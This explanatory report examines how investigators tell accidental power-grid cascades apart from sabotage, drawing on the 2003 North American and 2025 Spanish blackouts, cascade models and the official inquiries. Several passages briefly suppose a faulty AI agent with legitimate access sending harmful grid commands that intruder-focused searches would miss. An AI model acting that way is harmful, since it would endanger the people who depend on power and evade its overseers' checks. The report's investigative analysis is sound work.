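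Staff at the sites would not have noticed anything wrong. Power Magazine observed in 2026 that the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's event log, because the backup system has worked as intended. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares the grid's records with the customers' settings.

Virginia lost a similar amount of demand again in February 2025, and about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation from the regional grid operator PJM, calls the latest event the largest of its kind that PJM has experienced. A conductor had pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Most of the demand left the grid within half a minute, in a common-cause failure. That drove the voltage up, and by PJM's account the high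 voltage then caused more data centres to leave about a minute later, in a small cascade.

The region keeps adding data centres, and their sensitivity to voltage has not been fixed. "We feel they are disconnecting too early," the chair of PJM's operating committee said, according to PJM. This explains three such events in two years better than sabotage does, although they might look like someone rehearsing an attack because the last was more than twice the size of the others.

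### Alarms that fail in silence

On 14 August 2003, control-room alarms in Ohio stopped working just as power lines began to fail. It is natural to suspect an intruder in such a case, because someone trying to cause a blackout would have good reason to keep operators from seeing the failures.

The physical part of that blackout was an ordinary overload cascade. Three high-voltage lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees the company had failed to trim, and disconnected. The failure eventually spread to eight US states and Canada and cut off power to 50 million people. Operators might have stopped it early by reducing the load on the lines, but they saw nothing on their screens that gave them a reason to.

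The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* traces the computer failure to a race condition in the alarm program, an error that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. Two processes gained write access to the same data at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. It gave no error message. New events piled up, and within half an hour the server running the program failed as well. A backup server took over and failed too.

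The operators had no way of knowing that their information was old. When people phoned to warn them that conditions were getting worse, the operators discounted the calls because the calls contradicted a screen they trusted.

People suspected Blaster, a computer worm that had begun spreading across the internet three days earlier. The control-room software did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it, but GE Energy, which made the software, did not immediately rule out some other effect of the worm. Engineers took about eight weeks to search about a million lines of code and reproduce the failure in a laboratory. To reproduce it, they had to slow the program down while feeding it alarms, because the error needed a coincidence lasting a few thousandths of a second. The software had run for more than three million hours at other times and places without anyone seeing the fault.

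Reproducing the failure was strong evidence because it showed that the program could stop in this way without an intruder. Investigators can rarely do this in the first days. For two months nobody knew why the alarms had stopped, and it was reasonable to ask whether the worm was responsible.

Strain on the grid probably helped trigger the fault, which would partly explain why the timing seems too neat. The fault had stayed hidden for three million hours, then appeared on the same afternoon that the lines began to touch the trees. It needed an unusual combination of events and alarms, and a grid under strain produces more of those than a quiet one.

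A blackout can also look deliberate because people rarely investigate the afternoons when a blackout was avoided. Suppose a utility loses several lines on a thousand afternoons, its alarms fail on one of them, and its operators always recover when the alarms work. The only blackout will happen on the afternoon the alarms fail. Anyone who studies only that blackout will see a one-in-a-thousand coincidence, and nobody will hold an inquiry into the other 999 afternoons. Large blackouts happen when several unlikely things go wrong together, so an investigator should expect to find coincidences in them.

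### Waves of failures among Spanish solar inverters

Automatic equipment can cause repeated faults, as in the Virginia case above, where reclosing produced six on a fixed schedule. Such repetition looks deliberate because people expect accidental faults to happen once, at random, and expect a person who fails the first time to try again. A harder case comes from Spain, where a security researcher looked for signs of an attack and found many, but concluded that there had been no attack.

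Ruben Santamarta published the analysis, *A new Cyber-Physical Angle in Spain's Blackout*, on Reversemode in June 2025, the day after the Spanish government released its own report on the blackout. An anonymous source had supplied data from thousands of solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, at sites ranging from household rooftops to small industrial installations. The data included each inverter's region and once-a-minute readings of its power output, voltages and several other measurements.

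Researchers had warned for about ten years that someone who controlled enough inverters could disturb the grid by switching them all at once. Santamarta therefore searched for inverters whose output suddenly dropped to zero or nearly zero, or jumped back up. One was working normally at 11:10, had stopped by 11:11 and was back at full output by 11:15. While it was stopped, the voltage on the panel side rose towards the level that panels reach when nothing draws current from them. This suggests that the inverter had stopped while the panels were still in sunlight, which a passing cloud would not explain.

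The search flagged 28.25% of the inverters in Andalusia, in the south, where the final cascade began, and 8.24% of those in Catalonia, in the north-east. The data included similar numbers of inverters from each region, so sample size does not explain why the southern rate was about 3.4 times as high.

Santamarta then counted how many inverters showed the pattern in each minute from 10:00 until the blackout. They came in waves about half an hour apart, with Andalusia contributing the most, followed by the other southern regions. By this point the data closely resembled what the warnings had described, with large numbers of devices in the same part of the country repeatedly switching off and on nearly together in the hours before a national blackout.

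The interpretation changed when Santamarta compared the inverter counts with voltage data from the grid. The power company Endesa had shown a slide of that morning's voltage swings at four of its large power stations, all in northern Spain, and the peaks lined up with those in the inverter counts. Either the inverters had caused the swings, or the swings had disturbed the inverters, which might then have made matters worse.

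Santamarta judged the first "extremely unlikely, almost inconceivable". An attacker would have needed control of tens of thousands of inverters. To cause this particular blackout, they would also have had to predict how dozens of inverter models, the large solar plants and the local networks would react together. That would have taken as much knowledge as the national grid operator and the local network companies had between them.

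The second explanation was ordinary inverter behaviour. Many inverters are designed to stop feeding the grid briefly when the voltage goes outside set limits and to resume when it recovers, which engineers call momentary cessation. Most of the flagged inverters did resume within a few minutes, but some shut down and stayed off. Santamarta attributed the difference to their design and settings. Ordinary faults had caused similar behaviour before. In Texas in June 2022, a fault at a conventional power station led solar plants to cut their output by about 2.5 gigawatts within seconds. Santamarta concluded that a cyberattack could be "99.99% ruled out", though this figure expresses confidence and was not calculated.

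The conclusion is very probably right, but some of the arguments for it are weaker than others. The argument from difficulty applies only to an attacker who planned the whole outcome. Someone merely experimenting with inverters they had broken into would not have needed a model of the Spanish grid. Arguments that nobody could know enough to do this also become weaker as AI systems make specialist knowledge easier to obtain.

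The match with the voltage swings is better evidence, but matching times do not show which caused the other. To settle that, an investigator would want to see whether the voltage moved before or after the inverters stopped. Data taken once a minute cannot show this, because the oscillation that began at 12:03 went through nearly 40 complete swings in a minute, and the collapse took 27 seconds from the first large trip to the end. Santamarta did not know whether each value was an average over the minute or a single reading, and so gave little weight to the inverters' own measurements of grid voltage and frequency.

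The half-hourly waves also differed from the oscillations that the panel studied, which started only at 12:03. The waves correspond to slower voltage movements earlier in the morning. Utility records reproduced in scatalan's *2025-April-28*, a university blog, show voltage fluctuating from 10:00 at one site in the 220-kilovolt network. The reason the waves came roughly every half hour is not established. Changes in generators' schedules are one possible cause, since electricity markets work in fixed blocks of time and the government's report suggested that prices were the most likely reason for a drop in solar output that morning.

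Santamarta checked that the anonymous source's data was genuine but did not say how, so nobody else can repeat the check. Because the source is anonymous, readers also can't tell whether the inverters all came from one manufacturer or one monitoring service. If they did, a quirk of that company's equipment could explain some of the pattern. Santamarta expected the percentages to hold for the whole country, where such installations had a capacity of more than 8 gigawatts, but that depends on the sample being typical. Without a comparison with another day, it is also impossible to tell whether 28% of Andalusian inverters behaving like this is unusual for a sunny spring morning.

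Better evidence came nine months later, when the ENTSO-E panel obtained data from two inverter manufacturers. Power Magazine reports that the panel found a clear correlation between voltage rises on the main network and rooftop systems shutting down on overvoltage protection. This supports Santamarta's reading for the inverters that tripped as the blackout approached, but it is less informative about the waves at 10:00 and 11:00.

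Santamarta's search was meant to find devices that had switched off suddenly and together, and it did. An attack on inverters would produce that pattern, but so would an ordinary grid disturbance, which is far more common. The pattern was a good reason to investigate further, and doing so revealed the voltage swings.

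## What do models of coupled networks predict about how failures spread?

The waves of inverter shutdowns in Spain looked like an attack until Santamarta compared them with the grid's voltage. An investigator can make a similar comparison for a whole cascade by using a model to estimate how far the failure would have spread without interference. Researchers use three main kinds of model. Branching processes count outages, interdependent-network models track which parts of two linked systems stay connected, and dynamic simulations calculate a grid's electrical behaviour moment by moment.

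Researchers have mostly used such models to estimate the risk of future blackouts, and much less often to explain past ones. The same is true of newer work with machine learning. *Machine learning applications in cascading failure analysis in power systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2024) sorts about forty studies by purpose, and its category for root-cause analysis is empty.

### Each outage causes a few more

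*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) applies a branching process to power line outages. Each outage causes a random number of further outages in the next stage, with an average of λ (lambda). The cascade ends when a stage contains no outages.

If a cascade starts with Z outages, the next stage has λZ on average, the one after that λ²Z, and so on. When λ is below 1, these averages shrink and the expected total is Z/(1 − λ). With two initial outages and λ = 0.4, the stages average 2, 0.8, 0.32 and so on, for a total of about 3.3. Doubling λ to 0.8 triples the expected total to 10.

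Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. With λ = 0.8, there is a 20% chance that nothing else fails after the first two outages, and the standard deviation of the total number of outages is about 14, which is larger than the average. A cascade that starts with two failed lines and ends with 25 out is well within the normal range for this model.

Dobson and Carreras estimated λ from 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They grouped the outages by time alone. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, because operators have usually finished responding by then, and a gap of more than a minute started a new stage, because automatic equipment acts faster than that. The average λ was 0.29, but λ rose as cascades went on, from 0.18 at the first step to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 at the next three, before levelling off near 0.75. The model's distribution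 of cascade sizes closely matched the records, but its parameters came from those same records, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict new cascades.

Although the obvious explanation for the rise is that each loss weakens the grid, some of it could come from mixing calm days with stormy ones. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analysed 14 years of records containing 6,687 cascades, 84% of which never got past the first stage. It estimated λ at 0.13 for cascades with no weather-related cause and 0.55 for the 21% that had one. Even if λ stayed fixed at those two values, the average over all cascades would climb from 0.22 to 0.35, 0.48 and 0.53, because the calm-weather cascades die out and leave the stormy ones. This is close to the measured rise over the first three steps, but it cannot explain the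 later values near 0.75.

The gap between 0.13 and 0.55 is probably too wide, because a cascade counted as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather code, and long cascades had more chances to include one. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) avoids this problem because it uses separate storm records from NOAA, the US weather agency. In its fitted curve, 3.7% of cascades during storms reach ten or more stages, compared with 0.4% at other times. Length alone is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, especially in a storm. Even in calm weather, a utility with nearly 480 cascades a year should expect one or two that long.

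Sorting by time also groups some unrelated outages. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, assigned random times to the recorded outages, and λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, a value due entirely to coincidence.

A larger study area will contain more unrelated outages that happen at the same time. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data*, therefore grouped outages only if they were close in both time and place. They represented each outage as a cylinder whose base is a circle on the map and whose height is the outage's duration, up to a set limit. Outages belong to the same event if their cylinders overlap, directly or through a chain of other cylinders. The ten largest events they found in Massachusetts records closely matched documented severe weather.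 When officials say that power, water and traffic signals "failed together", an investigator should first check how close the failures were in time and place, since they may have been an hour apart or on opposite sides of a state.

A branching process cannot distinguish a natural cascade from a provoked one, because it takes the initial outages as an input. Two lines disconnected by lightning give the same Z and the same expected total as two disconnected by a saboteur. The model also predicts only how many lines will fail, not which ones, so it cannot show that a particular line should have stayed in service.

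*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to several types of outage, each with its own average effect on every type. As an invented example, suppose each power outage causes, on average, 0.4 more power outages and stops 0.5 water pumps. Each stopped pump stops an average of 0.2 more pumps but causes no power outages, because the grid does not need the pumps. Two initial power outages then lead to an average of 3.3 power outages, including the first two, and 2.1 stopped pumps. The water failures add to the damage but do not prolong the blackout.

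### When two networks need each other

Some infrastructure networks depend on each other. A power station may need a communication network for its controls, while the communication network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models an idealised pair of such networks. Both have the same number of nodes (points such as power stations or computers), and the nodes within each network are linked at random. Each node also depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

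If some nodes in one network fail at random, their partners in the second network fail too, which cuts other nodes off from that network's main cluster. The partners of those nodes then fail in the first network, and so on until the failures stop or nothing is left.

A single random network in which each node has k links on average keeps a large working cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive an initial random failure. For two interdependent networks, the surviving share must be above about 2.46/k. With k = 4, the single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it loses that cluster, while the pair can lose only about 39%.

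The pair also collapses more suddenly than a single network, whose main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as random failures accumulate. In the pair with k = 4, the share of nodes still working drops from about 31% just above the threshold to zero just below it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same contrast between isolated and interdependent networks.

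The equations also show how a collapse unfolds step by step. If 60% of nodes survive the initial failure, just under the threshold, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four steps. The loss then slows to about two percentage points a step for a while, before the share drops from 22% to zero in three steps. In the model, the initial failure alone causes this final drop, though people who saw a real system stall and then collapse in this way might suspect a second attack.

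Buldyrev and colleagues' model can help show that a sudden collapse doesn't require an attacker, but it can't rule out an attack in a particular case because the calculation starts after the initial nodes have failed. The model also assumes that a node always fails when it loses its partner, which is too strict for most real equipment. A telephone exchange has batteries, for example, and a power station can often keep running without its data link.

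### How coupling can reduce the risk

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) argued that such models leave out two important facts about real grids. When a line fails, its power moves to parallel paths, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away. And operators use communication links to notice and relieve overloads.

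Utility records also show that failures can spread over long distances. Dobson and colleagues (2015) found that 60% of steps in a cascade went to a line that was not a neighbour of the previous one, 17% went to a neighbouring line, and 23% were repeat failures of the same line. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of network. The distance between two failures is therefore not enough to infer a second intruder.

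Korkali and colleagues tested the effect of coupling in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They made the communication network by copying the grid's layout and changing 10% of the connections at random, since power and communication networks tend to follow similar routes. They then disabled 5% of nodes at random, recalculated the power flows and disconnected overloaded lines until the cascade stopped. Once per simulated minute, a control centre collected readings from every node it could reach and reduced supply and demand where that would relieve overloads. Each estimate came from 1,000 random disturbances.

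They tried three assumptions about how failures pass between the two networks:

| Assumption | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Communications have batteries and survive power cuts | Less vulnerable |
| Communications may fail where customers lose power | Less vulnerable |
| A communication failure also cuts off the generators and customers at that node | More vulnerable |

Under the first two, the control centre's ability to stop a cascade outweighed any extra failures. Korkali and colleagues considered the third unrealistic, because engineers design equipment to prevent it. When they ran the type of model used by Buldyrev and colleagues on the same networks, coupling always made cascades worse.

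The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what a link does. A link that only transmits failures makes a system more fragile, while one that also carries help can make it safer. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that some connections between power grids reduce a grid's largest cascades because its neighbours absorb excess load, but too many make large cascades more frequent. An investigator therefore needs to know not only that two systems were connected, but also what passed between them on the day of the failure and whether backup supplies worked.

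Korkali and colleagues' model uses simplified equations that assume there is no reactive power, which the paper itself calls "not a particularly good assumption". The model therefore could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, which spread through high voltage. An investigator who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that the Spanish plants had no reason to disconnect. The model also assumes that the control centre's commands are always correct, so its favourable findings about coupling do not extend to a case in which an intruder or a faulty AI agent is sending the commands.

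Real equipment can also be partly working, which neither model allows for in its communication nodes. In *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026) let each element be working, degraded or failed. They disabled clusters of 16 to 37 of the 107 substations in a standard test grid with an added communication network. Even in the most severe case, the system kept about 60% of its operability. They based the relative severity of their scenarios on US outage records, but caution that the scale is not a physical conversion, so the 60% is not a forecast for a real storm. The result does suggest that coupled systems can be badly damaged without the total collapse that Buldyrev and colleagues' model predicts below its threshold.

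### Simulating a grid moment by moment

Dynamic simulations model real blackouts most closely. They calculate how generators speed up or slow down, how voltages change, and when each relay would disconnect its equipment. Engineers can compare the results with recorded events if they know the state of the grid and the relay settings beforehand.

*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) describes one such simulator and a test of it with randomly chosen pairs of initial failures. The sizes and durations of the simulated blackouts correlated well with historical trends. This is good evidence that the simulator produces realistic blackouts in general, but not that it can reproduce a particular one. Its results agreed with a simpler model's in the early stages of a cascade but differed substantially later. The results also depended heavily on assumptions about how customers'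 equipment behaves. If a simulation and a real blackout disagree in the last few seconds, the most likely reason is therefore an error in the simulation, so a mismatch at the start deserves more attention.

In *Dynamical Analysis of Power System Cascading Failures Caused by Cyber Attacks*, Rajkumar, Stefanov and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology ran dynamic simulations of cascades that began with cyberattacks. They concluded that attacks could make a cascade at least three times as fast as historical blackouts. This is plausible. Some of the same researchers had noted in *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids* (Subramaniam Rajkumar, Stefanov and colleagues, 2023) that cyber threats can affect many places at once, whereas accidental cascades usually need several rare events to coincide.

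The evidence for a threefold difference is weak, however. Rajkumar and colleagues chose the scenarios with the greatest impact, which would tend to produce fast cascades. They used a modified test grid with 39 nodes, while the historical blackouts happened on much larger grids. They studied only the fast phase of a cascade, and they ran no comparative experiments because they knew of no established method to compare theirs with. They acknowledged in their 2023 paper that real-world attack information was lacking, so they had little to check the simulated attacks against. A fairer test would start accidental and hostile cascades with equally severe initial losses on the same simulated grid. Speed would be evidence about the cause only if the hostile cascades were still faster; otherwise it would just reflect how much had failed at the start.

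Even a true threefold difference in speed would help little in a single case, because ordinary cascades vary by much more than that. Rajkumar and colleagues put the slow phase at minutes to hours and the fast phase at milliseconds to seconds. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large loss, without an attacker. Speed could help an investigator only if a simulation of the affected grid, in its condition that day, showed that an ordinary cascade should have taken much longer.

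### Water in 2003 and traffic in San Francisco

The August 2003 blackout spread beyond the power grid in a way these models don't capture. Cleveland and Detroit lost water pressure when the blackout stopped their pumps, and officials told residents to boil their water. Nearly all of the dependence ran one way, from electricity to water. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, each stopped pump would have disabled part of the grid in return, which did not happen.

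Water towers and reservoirs also delay failures by keeping pressure up for a while after the pumps stop, so one district may run dry hours after another even though both lost power in the same minute. None of the models above includes this storage. An investigator who did not know how much water each tank held might mistake the second loss of pressure for a separate event and look for whoever caused it.

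The link between power and traffic was stranger in the San Francisco outage of December 2025, when driverless cars stalled at dark signals. The outage left a third of the city without power, in some cases for three days, according to Focal News' *PG&E's 2025 Reliability Report Excludes Massive San Francisco Blackout, Officials Say* (2026). The cars had their own batteries and did not need the grid to keep moving. Human drivers can also get through a dark signal by treating the junction as an all-way stop. Traffic depended on the grid because of how the cars' software handled an unusual situation. An engineer listing everything in the city that needs electricity could easily have missed that dependence.

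The cars also stopped during the same period, though no cable or pipe connected them. This was a common-cause failure, like that of the Virginia data centres, because the cars ran similar software and met the same condition. An investigator using a model that included the shared software would have expected it.

The number of customers without power is a poor guide to how badly other services will suffer. Another San Francisco outage of similar size affected nearly 121,000 residents in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of customers in San Francisco without power, PG&E says* (2026) reported that traffic lights were out, but power appeared to be returning within about 20 minutes of the first count. In November 2026, a much smaller outage of just over 8,000 customers disrupted two lines of the BART rail network, according to Focal News' *Power Outage in Oceanview and Balboa Park Disrupts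 BART* (2026). The disruption depends on which services have backup power and how long it lasts. For traffic, Korkali and colleagues suggest backup batteries for the signals on important routes, much as New York considered after 2003.

### Joint failures with no expected path

Models can help an investigator most by showing which failures need no special explanation. If a line disconnected after it was overloaded according to the model, or a pump stopped because its substation had lost power, there was an expected path from one failure to the next. Failures that happened together but have no connection in the model are the ones worth flagging.

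Utility records show roughly how often ordinary events would raise such a flag. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, grouped power lines that disconnected within the same minute on two grids, one centred on Washington and Oregon and the other on New York. The lines in a group did not form a single connected piece of network in only 2.6% of cases on the first grid and 1.1% on the second, but that still comes to roughly 16 cases a year on the first and 7 on the second.

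Those percentages also make the flag look more selective than it is, because most of the groups contained only one line. In a 2017 study, Dobson and colleagues looked at cascades that began with exactly two outages. In 16% of them, the two lines had no substation in common. The figure was 26% in bad weather and 11% otherwise. The flag is therefore more informative in calm weather, but even then about one pair in nine would raise it.

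Coincidence explains only a few of these pairs. Unconnected pairs made up about 1.3% of all initial events, and Dobson and colleagues calculated that independent outages would produce double failures of any kind at most 0.2% of the time. Most of the pairs must therefore have had a shared cause that does not appear on a map of the lines. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu report that an earthquake caused one of the large groups in their data, and note that lightning can strike several places within a minute. For groups of three or more lines on the north-western grid, dispatchers attributed 15% of outages to lightning and 12% to automatic schemes that disconnect lines to protect the rest of the grid, and listed 11% as unknown. An unexplained joint failure is therefore fairly ordinary, and investigators should look further before treating it as a sign of sabotage.

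Suppose a substation fire blacks out the west of a city, and in the same minute the pumps stop at a waterworks in the east that still has electricity. A model of the grid would not explain why the pumps stopped, so the stoppage is worth flagging. Investigators might then learn that the pumps' control signals passed through a telephone exchange in the west whose batteries had failed, which would mean the model was missing a link. If they find no such link, no shared software and no employee who stopped the pumps as a precaution, unauthorised interference becomes a more serious possibility.

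Even if nothing is flagged, the initiating event could still be sabotage, since sabotage can start an otherwise ordinary cascade. A simulation can show that losing the first breaker was enough to cause the city's blackout, but not whether there was a hostile act.

Models of coupled networks cannot be used to tell whether a failure was deliberate, because none of their variables represents intent. A simulation produces the same blackout whether a badly set relay, a saboteur or a mistaken AI agent opened the breaker, so investigators have to check the records to find out why it opened.

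## How do investigators rule out an attack after a blackout?

The official inquiries into the North American blackout of 2003 and the Spanish blackout of 2025 both looked for an attack and reported no evidence of one. The first relied mostly on interviews and a strong explanation of the physical failure. The second searched computer records much more thoroughly, but its physical explanation had more gaps.

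### How the 2003 investigators divided the work

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force asked a Security Working Group of American and Canadian specialists in physical and computer security to determine whether a "malicious cyber event" had caused the blackout or contributed to it. They defined this as manipulating data, software or hardware to deliberately disrupt the systems behind the electricity supply. A computer worm that reached a control room by chance would not meet that definition, nor would a mistake by an AI agent, although the group looked into worms anyway.

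The group concentrated on the companies where a separate team of engineers had found the failure began. It interviewed staff from three utilities, two regional grid operators, a regional reliability council and GE, which made the alarm software. One sub-team examined computer networks and known software flaws, and another reviewed intelligence reports with police and security agencies. The US Secret Service and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police led a team that visited sites, asked about locks, cameras and alarms around server rooms, and considered whether an employee could have been responsible. Two more sub-teams covered maintenance procedures and supporting equipment such as cooling and backup power.

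The last of the six sub-teams checked each root cause that the engineers identified for any link to deliberate wrongdoing, a method that any later inquiry could copy. Almost any company's computers contain something odd, so this kept the search for an attacker focused on the events behind the blackout. But if the engineers are wrong about where a failure began, the security team will search the wrong company.

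### A worm and a claim of responsibility

Investigators had reason to suspect the Blaster worm because another worm had already affected the power industry. In January 2003, Slammer had taken down monitoring computers at an idle nuclear plant owned by FirstEnergy, the company whose alarms failed that August. NERC found that Slammer had also blocked commands at other utilities, though it caused no outages.

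The security group reviewed a US government study that modelled internet traffic to see whether the Blaster worm correlated with the blackout. The study supported the group's finding that worms had no significant effect on the systems that generated and delivered power. But a study of the whole internet could easily miss one infected computer in one control room. The laboratory test in which the alarm software failed without any worm was better evidence.

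Investigators also had reason to suspect terrorists. In late July, American and Canadian agencies had warned energy companies that al-Qaeda might use explosives against power plants on the US east coast that summer. Four days after the blackout, the news outlet Al-Hayat published a claim, attributed to al-Qaeda, that the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades had hit two main power plants on Osama bin Laden's orders.

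The group did not explain in its statement how it had caused the blackout, and the one detail investigators could check was wrong. They found no deliberate damage to power stations or lines, and the little damage to the lines had natural causes. Larry Mefford of the FBI told Congress that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking" and that the FBI could not confirm that the group existed. Anyone can claim responsibility for a blackout, so investigators should give a claim weight only if it contains details that outsiders could not have known and that turn out to be true.

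### An engineer who forgot to switch a program back on

The security group also compiled a timeline of that afternoon's computer failures, which gives ordinary causes for events that look suspicious side by side. At 12:40, an engineer at MISO, a regional grid operator, switched off the automatic trigger of a program that estimated the state of the network every five minutes. This was normal procedure when the program's results were inconsistent. The engineer found that the program was treating a line as in service although it had been out since 12:12, and corrected the problem by 13:00. The engineer then forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch at 13:30. FirstEnergy's alarms failed at 14:14.

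Two organisations watching the same grid had therefore lost an important tool within two hours, and at one of them an employee had switched it off. The group traced the losses to a forgotten step at MISO and a software fault at FirstEnergy, and found no sign that either had led to the other. Someone who knew only about the timing and the employee's action might have suspected a plot. The group got the times from staff at the two organisations and described them all as approximate.

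### The logs that nobody examined in 2003

The group did not examine some of the records most likely to reveal an intruder. After reviewing interviews, telephone transcripts, intelligence and the engineers' documents, it decided it did not need logs from routers, firewalls, intrusion detection systems or the control-room software. After the interim report of November 2003, it held more interviews but collected no other data.

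The conclusion therefore depended heavily on what people had noticed. FirstEnergy's dispatchers had taken nearly 90 minutes to realise that their alarm program had stopped, so they could easily have missed an intrusion in the same computers. The group also found that IT staff at some organisations lacked the tools, documents and skills to examine these systems forensically. Some organisations also had loose access controls. If an intruder had left traces, quite possibly nobody would have seen them.

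The final report is inconsistent about how much this matters. One passage says the data gave enough certainty to exclude a malicious cyber cause, while another says an attack "cannot be ruled out entirely". The group also limited its findings to the organisations it had surveyed. SC Magazine's headline, *Malware not a factor in Aug. 14 blackout*, left out these qualifications, although the article reported that the group had found "no evidence".

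### How Spain searched its control rooms

Spain set up an inquiry two days after the blackout of 28 April 2025. A government committee created one working group for the electricity system and another for cybersecurity, with members from the military cyber command, the intelligence service's cryptology centre and other security bodies. The committee finished its report in about seven weeks.

The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis*, available in English, describes how the cybersecurity group worked at three levels. The group studied documents and data and inspected systems on site at the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and at the control centres from which companies run their power plants. For the plants, it relied on documents and on data requested from the control centres.

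Six teams carried out the inspections, two from each of Spain's three national computer emergency response organisations. Each team had at least a threat analyst, two specialists in office networks, two in OT and a police officer. More than 75 people took part, including the analysts who processed the material afterwards. The teams visited the control centres of 14 companies. The energy ministry decided which sites to check first, based on what the electricity group was learning about the failure.

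The teams gave priority to the collapse at 12:33 and the 15 minutes before it. They then looked at the rest of that day, 27 April and earlier days, up to a limit of seven. They gathered about 133 gigabytes of data and checked more than 1,000 public internet addresses against databases of known threats and weaknesses. They also studied the methods used in attacks on other countries' grids. They watched hacker forums for claims of responsibility or offers of stolen data but found nothing relevant.

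The committee published the list of traces that the group looked for. It gave separate results for only some of them:

| Trace sought | Published result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to control centres | None detected |
| An intruder moving from one system to another | None detected between office and OT networks, and none recorded by network probes where these existed |
| Malicious code | No sign of it in the control centres' protection systems |
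| Use of security weaknesses, successful or not | Weaknesses found, but no sign that anyone had used them |
| Unauthorised alterations | General finding only |
| Systems that crashed because of deliberate overloading or for no known reason | General finding only |
| Uncontrolled signals or commands that could affect other systems | General finding only |
| Other activity outside a company's control or procedures | General finding only |

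Overall, the group found nothing to suggest a cybersecurity event directly related to the blackout. It also reported no harmful activity in any of the logs it examined, so it would probably have mentioned a suspicious command to disconnect a plant if it had found one. A separate answer about commands would still have been useful, because they could show whether someone switched plants off remotely.

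The group designed the list to catch intruders. An AI agent with permission to use a company's systems could send a harmful command without breaking in or leaving malicious code. Only the items on alterations, commands and unusual activity would be likely to reveal such a command. Investigators who suspected an agent would also need to know which automated systems had permission to act that day.

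### How far the Spanish search could see

The Government of Spain found no signs of a cyberattack "in the entities analysed", but it qualified this finding by citing the scope and limits of the work, and the limits were considerable.

Companies cooperated voluntarily. Most answered, but some information came late and some had not arrived when the committee finished. Some plants share a grid connection through a jointly owned company, whose partners debated whether to cooperate at all. Outsiders can check little of this, because only one of the 67 organisations the committee asked freely gave permission to publish its information. The published version hides the names of many companies and plants.

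Some companies had no central store of logs, and the central stores at others lacked records the investigators wanted. The committee says it overcame the gaps in monitoring and central records with more than 1,200 hours of work. Such work can gather scattered records, but it cannot recover events that no device recorded.

The seven-day limit was suited to checking whether someone had acted on the day of the blackout. It would miss most of an intrusion as long as the nine-month one in Ukraine, or a change someone made to a setting in March. The inspectors could still have found an older malicious file, because it would also have been present in the final week.

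The search is probably weakest at the power plants. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the oscillations before the collapse on possible internal anomalies at a generating plant, and the later losses of generation on defective disconnections. The committee also noted that a conventional unit in the south, which was supposed to control voltage, behaved differently from the other units and from how it had behaved in an earlier episode of high voltage. An investigator would want to inspect such plants directly, but the cybersecurity group studied plants through data from their control centres. Those data should show commands the control centres sent, but might not show a change made at the plant itself.

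None of this is evidence of tampering. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the plants, and equipment often behaves oddly for ordinary reasons. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed, which years of lax practice explain better than a series of break-ins.

### What finding nothing is worth

Finding no evidence of an attack supports the conclusion that there was none only to the extent that the search would have found traces of a real attack.

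Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance that a blackout was an attack, and that their search never mistakes innocent records for hostile ones. If the search would detect 80% of attacks, finding nothing reduces the chance to 0.2%. If it would detect only 30%, the chance falls to just 0.7%. The figures change a great deal if there was already a good reason for suspicion, such as a specific and credible threat:

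| Chance of an attack before the search | After a search that detects 30% of attacks | After a search that detects 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and neither inquiry estimated how many attacks its search would have detected. That cannot be inferred from the 133 gigabytes collected in Spain, because a large archive may still lack the relevant records. Investigators could get a rough estimate by placing harmless test traces in similar systems and counting how many an inspection team found. The detection rate would probably differ from place to place. If a search is better at detecting intrusions in control centres than in power plants and finds none, investigators should place more of their remaining suspicion on the plants.

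A physical explanation also helps show whether an attack was needed to cause the blackout. The U.S. Department of Energy (2004) sorted the causes of the 2003 blackout into four groups: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from regional coordinators. Investigators could independently confirm several of the main steps, including the overgrown trees and the alarm fault.

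If these causes were enough to black out the region, any intruder in FirstEnergy's computers did not cause the outage, like whoever planted the malicious file in the winter-storm example. The best defence of the security group's decision not to examine the firewall logs is that they were unlikely to change the explanation of the blackout. But the logs might have revealed interference, so the decision left it uncertain whether anyone had tampered with the systems.

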